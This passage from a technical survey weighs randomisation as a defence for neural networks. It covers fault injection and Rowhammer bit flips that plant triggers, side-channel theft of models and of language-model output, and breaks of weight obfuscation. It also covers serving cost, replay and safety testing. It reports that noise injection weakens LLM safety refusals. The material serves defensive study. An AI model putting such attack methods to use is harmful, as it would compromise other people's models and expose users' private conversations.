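*DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues) uses shuffling to protect networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. If several cloud customers share a chip, one of them can build a circuit that suddenly draws a lot of power. This disturbs the voltage and can corrupt another customer's weights on their way from external memory to the chip. An attack called Deep-Dup finds the most damaging moments to do this by trial and error. It requires no knowledge of the network's design, but it relies on the weights arriving in the same order every time.

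For every inference, DeepShuffle shuffles the outputs of one layer into a new order and rearranges the next layer's inputs to match. Layers whose outputs are added together have to use the same order. The chip fetches the weights from their usual addresses in a new sequence, so no stored data has to move, and inference takes only 2.4% to 2.8% longer.

The table shows how many rounds of attack it took to ruin each network's accuracy, or the accuracy left after the 1,000-round limit. The first two networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the others classify ImageNet photographs.

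| Network | Accuracy before attack | Without shuffling | With shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 90.1% | 12.0% after 241 rounds | 72.8% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 90.8% | 11.8% after 68 | 11.8% after 456 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 0.2% after 213 | 6.8% after 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.5% after 374 | 60.7% after 1,000 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.1% | 0.1% after 2 | 1.9% after 20 |

At 6.8% accuracy, ResNet-18 is not usable as a classifier, though Luo and colleagues count it as a success. Shuffling makes carefully aimed faults behave more like random faults, which large networks tolerate much better than compact networks do.

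With a different attack setting, ResNet-20 lasted longer the more often the order was shuffled. It failed after 16 rounds without shuffling, 73 with a shuffle every five inferences, 93 with one every two and 193 with one every time. It isn't obvious why shuffling every five inferences was so much worse than shuffling every time, since each round used 10,240 inferences and the order still changed about 2,000 times per round.

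An attacker who knows about the defence can test more candidate moments in each round. This reduces the number of rounds but usually increases the total number of inferences. Across the settings Luo and colleagues tried, the fewest inferences needed to ruin ResNet-20 was about 164,000 without shuffling and about 1.17 million with it, roughly seven times as many.

### Leaving the network at a random exit

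Because DeepShuffle leaves the weights at their usual addresses, it shouldn't hinder someone who corrupts them there. One way to do this is *Rowhammer*, which accesses rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that cut an ImageNet network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping only 13 of its 93 million bits. The paper's own defence is against subtler attacks, which make the network misclassify one chosen image or any image that carries a secret trigger.

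Aegis adds a small classifier after each hidden layer, so that the network can answer without running to the end. For each input it does the following:

1. Pick between three and five of these exits at random.
2. Run the network until it reaches one of the chosen exits whose confidence is above a threshold, typically 95%, and return that exit's answer.
3. If none is confident enough, use the deepest of the chosen exits.

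In Aegis, flipped bits in a late layer don't affect an input that has already exited the network. Aegis does not always preserve the model's output, because two exits can give different answers for the same image, and it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. It also trains its added classifiers on the outputs of a deliberately damaged network.

The next table gives the success rates of an attack that plants a trigger by flipping up to 50 bits, averaged over eight combinations of network and image collection. The attacker knows how each defence works.

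| Defence | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88% |
| Exits with a fixed rule | 75% |
| Random exits | 46% |
| Random exits and training on damage | 37% |

Randomness accounts for most of the improvement here. The three attacks that Wang and colleagues adapted to Aegis succeeded between 10% and 61% of the time. Those rates are still high if an attacker can show the trigger more than once. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 75% of the time.

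The choice of exit may also be less random than it seems. In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a piece of student coursework, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that images of handwritten digits left mostly through early exits. Nearly every exit is confident on such easy images, so the shallowest of the chosen exits usually gives the answer. With three exits chosen from 15, one of the first five would then give the answer 74% of the time, and an attacker could concentrate on the early layers.

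Saragih and colleagues also tested Aegis against simple adversarial examples. At one attack strength, a digit-reading network was 94.7% accurate without Aegis and 86.0% with it, so protecting the memory made the network easier to fool through its inputs.

### Reading a model from its traces

Side-channel attackers usually need many recordings of a machine's power use, timing or memory activity to average out the noise. Suppose one unit's weight shifts the power reading at a known moment by d. If the system shuffles the order in which it computes 64 units, that unit is active at that moment only one time in 64, so the average shift falls to d/64. Noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of recordings, so the attacker needs 64², or 4,096, times as many.

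The attacker can do better by adding up the readings from all 64 moments. Every total includes the full shift d, while the noise grows only by a factor of √64, or 8. The attacker needs about 64 times as many recordings, which may still be practical to collect on a busy server.

Koblah and colleagues describe two broader families of protection, *hiding* and *masking*. Hiding makes the signal weaker relative to the noise, by adding noise or evening out power use. Masking splits each secret value into random parts. A chip could compute 2·x1 as 7·x1 − 5·x1 on one request and as 11·x1 − 9·x1 on the next, so no single multiplication uses the real weight, 2.

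Other attackers want the architecture, which they recover by training a neural network to translate traces into a list of layers. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) misleads this translator by adding layers that don't change the output, splitting layers in two and duplicating units. The sequence recovered from an 18-layer network then differed from the true one by 44 edits, and inference took only 2% longer. But a wrong architecture can still perform well, and *AdvProtego* (Yan, Chang and colleagues) reports that NeurObfuscator sometimes made the stolen design 2.5% more accurate.

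Yan and colleagues argue that random delays don't stop these translators, which recognise a pattern even when it shifts in time, and that an attacker can remove random noise by repeating measurements. AdvProtego instead turns the trace into an adversarial example against the attacker's translator. The defender trains their own translator, calculates which small changes to a trace would mislead it most, and runs extra operations alongside the model to produce those changes. Yan and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on power, processor cache and graphics memory traces. However, an attacker who collects training traces while the defence is running might learn to translate them anyway, though switching among many crafted patterns would make that harder.

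### Profiling again after a shuffle

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is a good test of how often a system needs to shuffle. The attack targets the text that a language model writes on someone's own computer. The model produces each word or piece of a word as a number, called a token, and the processor looks up the matching text in a table. Each lookup disturbs one of 64 groups of slots in the processor's cache. A malicious program on the same core can detect which group without special privileges.

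Hundreds or thousands of tokens share each group, depending on the size of the model's vocabulary, so a single observation reveals very little. The attacker therefore *profiles* the system first, by sending prompts and recording the cache activity for answers they can see. They then train a language model to turn sequences of observations into text. On a laptop, the attack recovered the meaning of 58% of opening passages and 85% of full answers. Another language model judged these results leniently, accepting a reconstruction that had turned "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" into "Cyanobacteria and fungi". In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the attack succeeded on 30% of opening passages.

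One of the two software libraries in the tests already randomises its table's layout each time the program starts. This made no difference to the attack, which recovered 59% of opening passages from that library on the same laptop. The layout was secret but stayed the same while the program ran, so the attacker could learn it.

Shuffling the table during use would make old profiles worthless, but Weiss and colleagues point out that the attacker can profile the system again. With 250 prompts that ask the model to repeat chosen words, collecting a profile takes about six minutes. With 7,650 ordinary-looking prompts, it takes about three hours. If profiling takes time P and the system shuffles at intervals of T, the share of each interval left for spying is

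1 − P/T

or zero if T is shorter than P.

| Time between shuffles | Exposed to six-minute profiling | Exposed to three-hour profiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 99.6% | 88% |
| One hour | 90% | 0% |
| Ten minutes | 40% | 0% |
| Five minutes | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are too optimistic, because an incomplete profile is also useful. The attacker starts with the most common tokens and can cover about 400 of them in one minute. The system therefore has to shuffle much faster than the attacker can collect a full profile, ideally before every answer. Even then, a token that appears twice in one answer disturbs the same group both times.

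Training the reconstruction model takes up to six hours for opening passages alone, but this does not give the defender extra time. An attacker can record a private conversation, profile the system before the next shuffle and train the model later.

Shuffling can also create a new leak. If the program finds each token's new position in a second table with a fixed layout, that lookup reveals the token just as before. One solution would be to shuffle the model's final outputs together with the text table, so that the model produces the new positions directly. DeepShuffle does not shuffle the final outputs, to avoid updating the labels.

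### Stolen files and readable draws

Someone who steals a consistently shuffled network has a working model, since every order gives the same answers. To protect a model file, the owner has to scramble it so that it no longer works and store the instructions for restoring it elsewhere. In *AI-MTD*, Gilkarov and Dubin do this by reordering the weights and storing the mapping on a separate server. Scrambling a file of about 2,500 MB took 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for encryption.

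That comparison overstates scrambling's advantage, because the encryption ran at only about 140 MB a second, far below what modern processors can manage. Reordering also leaves every weight's value visible, so a thief with an earlier version of the model might be able to match the values and restore the order. Gilkarov and Dubin detected tampering in all 129 altered files they tested, but the detection relied on a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which doesn't require reordering. Their design offers no protection once the user's own device is compromised.

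Companies that put a model on a customer's device face this problem from the start, because the customer can read the graphics processor's memory. Many designs disguise the weights in that memory and keep the secret for undoing the disguise in a protected part of the main processor. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists schemes that reorder weights, rescale them or add a mask. One of them, ShadowNet, adds random masks, then shuffles the result, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on it.

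Disguises that take little computation tend to have a structure that attackers can exploit. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks a design that saves time by building all its noise from a fixed set of patterns. The attacker learns the patterns, cancels them out, then activates one input at a time to see where the shuffle sends it. Repeating this for every layer reveals the whole model. A newer scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a shared mask before shuffling, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) also breaks it.

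Randomising the model afresh for every request would defeat attacks that need many observations of the same variant, but not an intruder who can read the current variant in full. Such an intruder can see where every weight is without profiling the model. Frequent changes may still protect the current variant from corruption, because Rowhammer takes tens or even hundreds of seconds to flip a single bit, and the system may replace the variant before then. The intruder would do better to corrupt the stored base model. An intruder who wants to steal the model needs only one complete variant, which will keep working however often the operator changes the original.

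## The cost in accuracy, speed and reproducibility

Randomisation affects every request, though only some come from attackers. It causes extra mistakes on harmless inputs and usually slows the service, and the operator can no longer check an answer by repeating the request.

### Accuracy against variety

A variant close to the trained model keeps its accuracy but shares most of its weak spots. A more distant variant may have different weak spots, but it gets more ordinary inputs wrong. The table shows this for the toy network, with Gaussian noise on all six weights. The original sign is at (0.6, 0.5) and the altered one is at (0.54, 0.56).

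| Size of noise | Draws averaged | Original sign right | Altered sign right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 25 | Almost 100% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 100 | Almost 100% | 1% |

Adding more noise can at best give the altered sign an even chance of being classified correctly, because its score starts on the wrong side of the decision boundary and the noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Much weaker noise already makes the network misclassify many ordinary signs.

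Averaging the scores of several draws restores accuracy because the noise cancels out. But the averaged model behaves much like the noise-free network, which always misreads the altered sign. Its answers also become nearly deterministic, and averaging 100 draws takes 100 times the computation. Lucas and colleagues saw similar results when they took votes among noisy images.

In principle, variants of a model can differ without losing accuracy. Two variants that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of ordinary inputs, but no such limit applies to altered inputs. Such variants are hard to find, however. The 18-layer scratch-ticket system, for example, gained 5.5 percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack but lost 4.2 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

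Suppose attackers alter a share q of the inputs and every wrong answer is equally costly. That system then reduces the total number of errors only if

5.5 × q > 4.2 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above 43%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 7%. A malware filter might well face that many attacks, but a photo-sorting service almost certainly wouldn't.

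### Sixty-four requests on one server

The cost in speed is greatest for language models, which write one token at a time. For each token, the processor normally has to read all the weights from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each occupies 16 GB. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the memory speed of Nvidia's H100 processor as 3.35 TB a second, so one pass over the weights takes

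16 / 3,350 = 0.0048 seconds

or 4.8 milliseconds. If 64 requests share the pass, each gets a token from it, and the server can produce at most about 13,400 tokens a second. If every request has its own weights, the processor needs 64 passes to produce the same 64 tokens. The limit drops to about 209 tokens a second for all the users together, and the weights take up 1,024 GB. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 13 of them.

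Sarkar and colleagues analyse this problem in terms of *arithmetic intensity*, the number of calculations a processor does for each byte it moves. An H100 needs about 300 calculations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, shared weights reach that level with a batch of 324 inputs. With separate weights for each input, the intensity never exceeds 1, however large the batch, because the processor uses each weight it fetches for only one input.

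The server could avoid storing 64 models by reading the base weights once and generating each request's noise inside the processor. But it would have to regenerate the noise for every token, which means 512 billion random numbers per pass. To finish a pass in 4.8 milliseconds, it would need to generate more than 100 trillion random numbers a second. That is probably out of reach, because each number takes several calculations.

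Reading a prompt is much less of a problem, because the model processes many tokens together. A 1,000-token prompt uses each weight 1,000 times, even if no other request uses the same randomised model. Small image classifiers such as Sardino's also avoid most of the slowdown, because they are quick to generate and their filters reuse each weight across the image.

### Cheaper kinds of draw

A *low-rank* addition changes a whole layer using few random numbers. Let W be a layer's weights, with m outputs and n inputs. The system draws a list A of m random numbers and a list B of n, and uses the weights

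W + c × A × Bᵀ

where c sets the size of the noise and A × Bᵀ is the table of all products of a number from A with a number from B. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

Wx + c × (B·x) × A

The server computes Wx for all requests together. For each request, it then multiplies x by B, which gives a single number, multiplies A by that number and adds the result to Wx. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the 8-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of such layers, each request would need about 8 MB for its own random numbers.

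Sarkar and colleagues use this method for training. They test many randomly altered copies of a model and move its weights towards the copies that do best. Every input in a batch can have its own alteration, and the method still reaches up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batch inference. They measured this on a simple linear model with noise generated in advance, so a complete system would probably be slower.

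They did not test the method as a defence. This kind of addition moves all of a layer's outputs along one random direction, and barely changes them when B·x is close to zero. The variants could therefore share more weak spots than variants with independent noise on every weight.

Adding noise to a layer's outputs also takes little compute. For a single token, independent Gaussian noise on every weight has exactly the same effect as suitably scaled independent noise on every output, so a layer with 4,096 outputs needs only 4,096 random numbers. But the equivalence holds only for one token at a time. If the system adds new noise at every token, a 500-token answer comes from 500 different draws of the noise.

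The server could also make one full draw per batch. Reading the base weights and writing a new copy takes about 10 milliseconds, plus the time to generate the noise. This is small compared with the 2.4 seconds needed for 500 tokens. But servers normally let requests join and leave a batch at every token, so new requests would have to wait for the next draw, or the draw would have to change in the middle of other people's answers. Sharing a draw also makes it much easier for an attacker to compare the answers to two requests in the same batch.

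The table compares these options for 64 requests. The limits leave out the time to generate noise and read each request's stored context.

| Kind of draw | Memory for weights | Most tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 GB | 13,400 |
| Separate weights for each request | 1,024 GB | 209 |
| Low-rank addition for each request | 16.5 GB | 13,000 |
| Noise on layers' outputs | 16 GB | 13,400 |
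| One full draw per batch | 32 GB | 13,400 |

Random precision saves work on a device that handles one request at a time, and *2-in-1 Accelerator* suggests using only low precisions when the battery is low or the surroundings are safe. On a shared server, random precision can add work. If the server stored the model separately at every precision from 4 to 16 bits and a batch used all of them, each pass would read 130 bits per parameter instead of 16. Random depth saves little on a shared server, because the processor has to read a layer's weights if any request in the batch needs them.

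### Measurements from servers with many adapters

Companies already serve models with small changes that vary by request. Many customers adapt a shared model to their own tasks with *adapters*, low-rank additions to its weights that they train rather than draw at random. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that a server can multiply all the requests' inputs by the shared weights in one operation, but cannot include the different adapters in that operation.

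In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128 raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter one. Per-request randomisation would need 256 adapters for the same batch.

Part of the slowdown comes from the software, which reserves enough processor capacity for each adapter to serve the whole batch. An adapter with 10 requests therefore gets 16 blocks of work when it needs one. Sizing the work to the busiest adapter cut the time spent on 128 adapters by about 28%. Random additions could also have a lower rank than trained adapters usually have, which would reduce the computation they need. The 91% that Sarkar and colleagues report and the doubling measured here are therefore best read as a rough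 range.

*LoRazor* saves further time by dropping a request's adapter partway through the answer. The full system handled up to three times as many requests as the standard software, while accuracy fell by an average of 2.89% in relative terms. A randomised defence could not safely drop its adapter partway through, because the rest of the answer would come from the base model, which the attacker may know.

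Adapters also take up memory that a server needs for the base weights and the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed (*InfiniLoRA*, 2026).

When a user sends another message, an ordinary server reuses that cache's results for the earlier conversation. Those results depend on the weights that produced them, so after a new draw the server has to process the whole conversation again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a workload meant to resemble a coding assistant's. It starts with a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, half of it already in the cache, and continues with five messages of 256 tokens. Each of the six answers has 768 tokens. An ordinary server would process about 9,500 input tokens over the session. With a new draw for every message, it would process about 114,000, or 12 times as many.

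Keeping one draw for the whole conversation avoids this delay, but an attacker can then send several messages to the same model. Reusing the old cache with new weights would also save time, and might do little harm if the noise is small, but each answer would then depend on all the earlier draws.

### Turning a seed into noise

Expanding a 32-byte seed into noise can take longer than running the model. *Perturbation-efficient Zeroth-order Optimization for Hardware-friendly On-device Training* (2025) measured this on a development board that combines a small Arm processor with reconfigurable circuits. The processor took 11.9 seconds to generate Gaussian noise for the 67 million weights of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. The reconfigurable circuits run that layer in 2 milliseconds. At the processor's rate, low-rank noise for the layer would take about 6 milliseconds, three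 times as long as running it.

Server processors generate random numbers much faster, and a small device could too if it had enough dedicated circuits. But *Event-triggered Implicit Perturbation for Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of Spiking Transformers* (2026) considers a separate generator for every weight impractical on a chip. Designers can reuse the output of a few generators across many weights, but this introduces correlations between them. These can make training less accurate, and in a defence they would make the variants more alike.

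### Replaying a disputed answer

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant challenges the decision. The bank can rerun the application if the model is fixed, but if the model is randomised, it first has to rebuild the variant that made the decision. That requires a record of the seed, the base model and the exact method for making variants. If physical noise disturbed the calculation directly, there is no seed to record and the bank can't reproduce the decision.

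Even the right seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server adds numbers in different orders depending on which other requests are in the batch. A tiny difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) cites tests of hosted models in which scores on a task differed by up to 70% between supposedly identical runs.

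Qin and colleagues define replay as follows. With the model and its deployment settings fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random choice of tokens must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. If the model is randomised, the draw that randomises it must also stay fixed.

The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, and their own system, Vosti. The tests varied the batch, how the program split up the prompt and how it used the cache. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons gave identical scores. Where there are two numbers, they are for different versions of the attention calculation.

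| Program and mode | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Many of the mismatches would not change the answer, since a difference in the last bit rarely affects which token the model picks. But a "deterministic" mode evidently can't guarantee exact replay for every model. Vosti is supported by a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions about the software and hardware. It fixes the order of the arithmetic in advance for each model's layout and rejects any configuration it does not include. New weights in the same layout should therefore cause no difficulty, but a new architecture for each request might need arithmetic that nobody has verified.

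Reproducible arithmetic is slower. In one test by Zhao and colleagues with 32 requests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode raised the time per token from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, while their system, CoRun, took 32.6 milliseconds. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch to a fixed size, so that the arithmetic always has the same shape. It also ties the random choice of tokens to the request rather than to its place in the batch. Filling batches works well on a busy server but wastes computation on a quiet one. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode when it filled the batch to more than 64 places.

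*LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing a reproducible answer could force the whole batch into the slower mode and cut the server's output by 56%. It proposes generating tokens quickly, checking them with reproducible arithmetic and redoing them when the results differ. This helps most when few requests need reproducible answers, but a bank may need them for every decision because it can't know in advance which ones its customers will dispute.

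A less demanding check might be enough for many disputes. The operator could log the answer as well as the seed, rebuild the variant and calculate how likely it was to produce each logged token, given the logged tokens before it. Rounding differences would stay small because the calculation uses the logged text instead of generating new text. This would show whether the variant could plausibly have given the answer, but would not prove that it did.

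Neither CoRun nor Vosti guarantees the same result on different hardware or in a different number format. To replay a request exactly, the operator may have to keep old processors and software for as long as someone could bring a complaint.

### Keeping the log secret

Someone who steals the log and has the base model can rebuild every past variant. If a secure random generator produced the seeds, the thief learns little that a fully informed attacker doesn't already know. It would be much more dangerous to log the generator's internal state, or the key in a design that computes seeds from inputs, because either would reveal future draws. A system that keeps one draw for a whole conversation must also keep that seed secret until the conversation ends. The log must also include users' prompts, which may be more sensitive than the seeds.

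A customer has to trust that the operator logged the real seed. A dishonest operator could try thousands of seeds after a complaint until one produced a more convenient answer. To rule this out, the operator could send a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed with every answer and reveal the seed only in a dispute. The fingerprint would not help an attacker find a 256-bit seed.

### Testing the safety of variants

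A variant that answers ordinary questions well may still be less safe than the original. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer of several open models. The noise raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. One model, Qwen2.5, went directly from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output.

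Shahani and Scheutz chose noise levels that clearly changed the models' behaviour but left their answers readable, so less noise might do less harm. Even so, few ways to randomise a language model take less computation than adding noise to a layer's outputs, and tests that measure only accuracy could miss this damage.

An operator can't test every variant that the system might draw. If they test n random variants and find no unsafe ones, they can be 95% confident that the share of unsafe variants is below about

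3 / n

Testing 300 variants would establish a limit of 1% on the share that are unsafe. At a million requests a day, up to 10,000 requests could still reach an unsafe variant. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require testing three million variants, each with a full set of test prompts, and the operator would have to repeat the work whenever the base model changed.

Randomness also makes it harder to test for adversarial examples. Lucas and colleagues propose searching the area around an input point by point. This is straightforward for a fixed model, which needs only one run per point, but a randomised model needs many. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs.

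The operator could instead test a fixed set of seeds in advance and choose only among those that pass. A thousand approved seeds would take up 32 KB, since the system can rebuild each variant from its seed when needed. A short list makes the seed easier to guess and a leak more damaging, but the loss may be small, since even 900 routes added less than one bit of security in the tests of hierarchical random switching.
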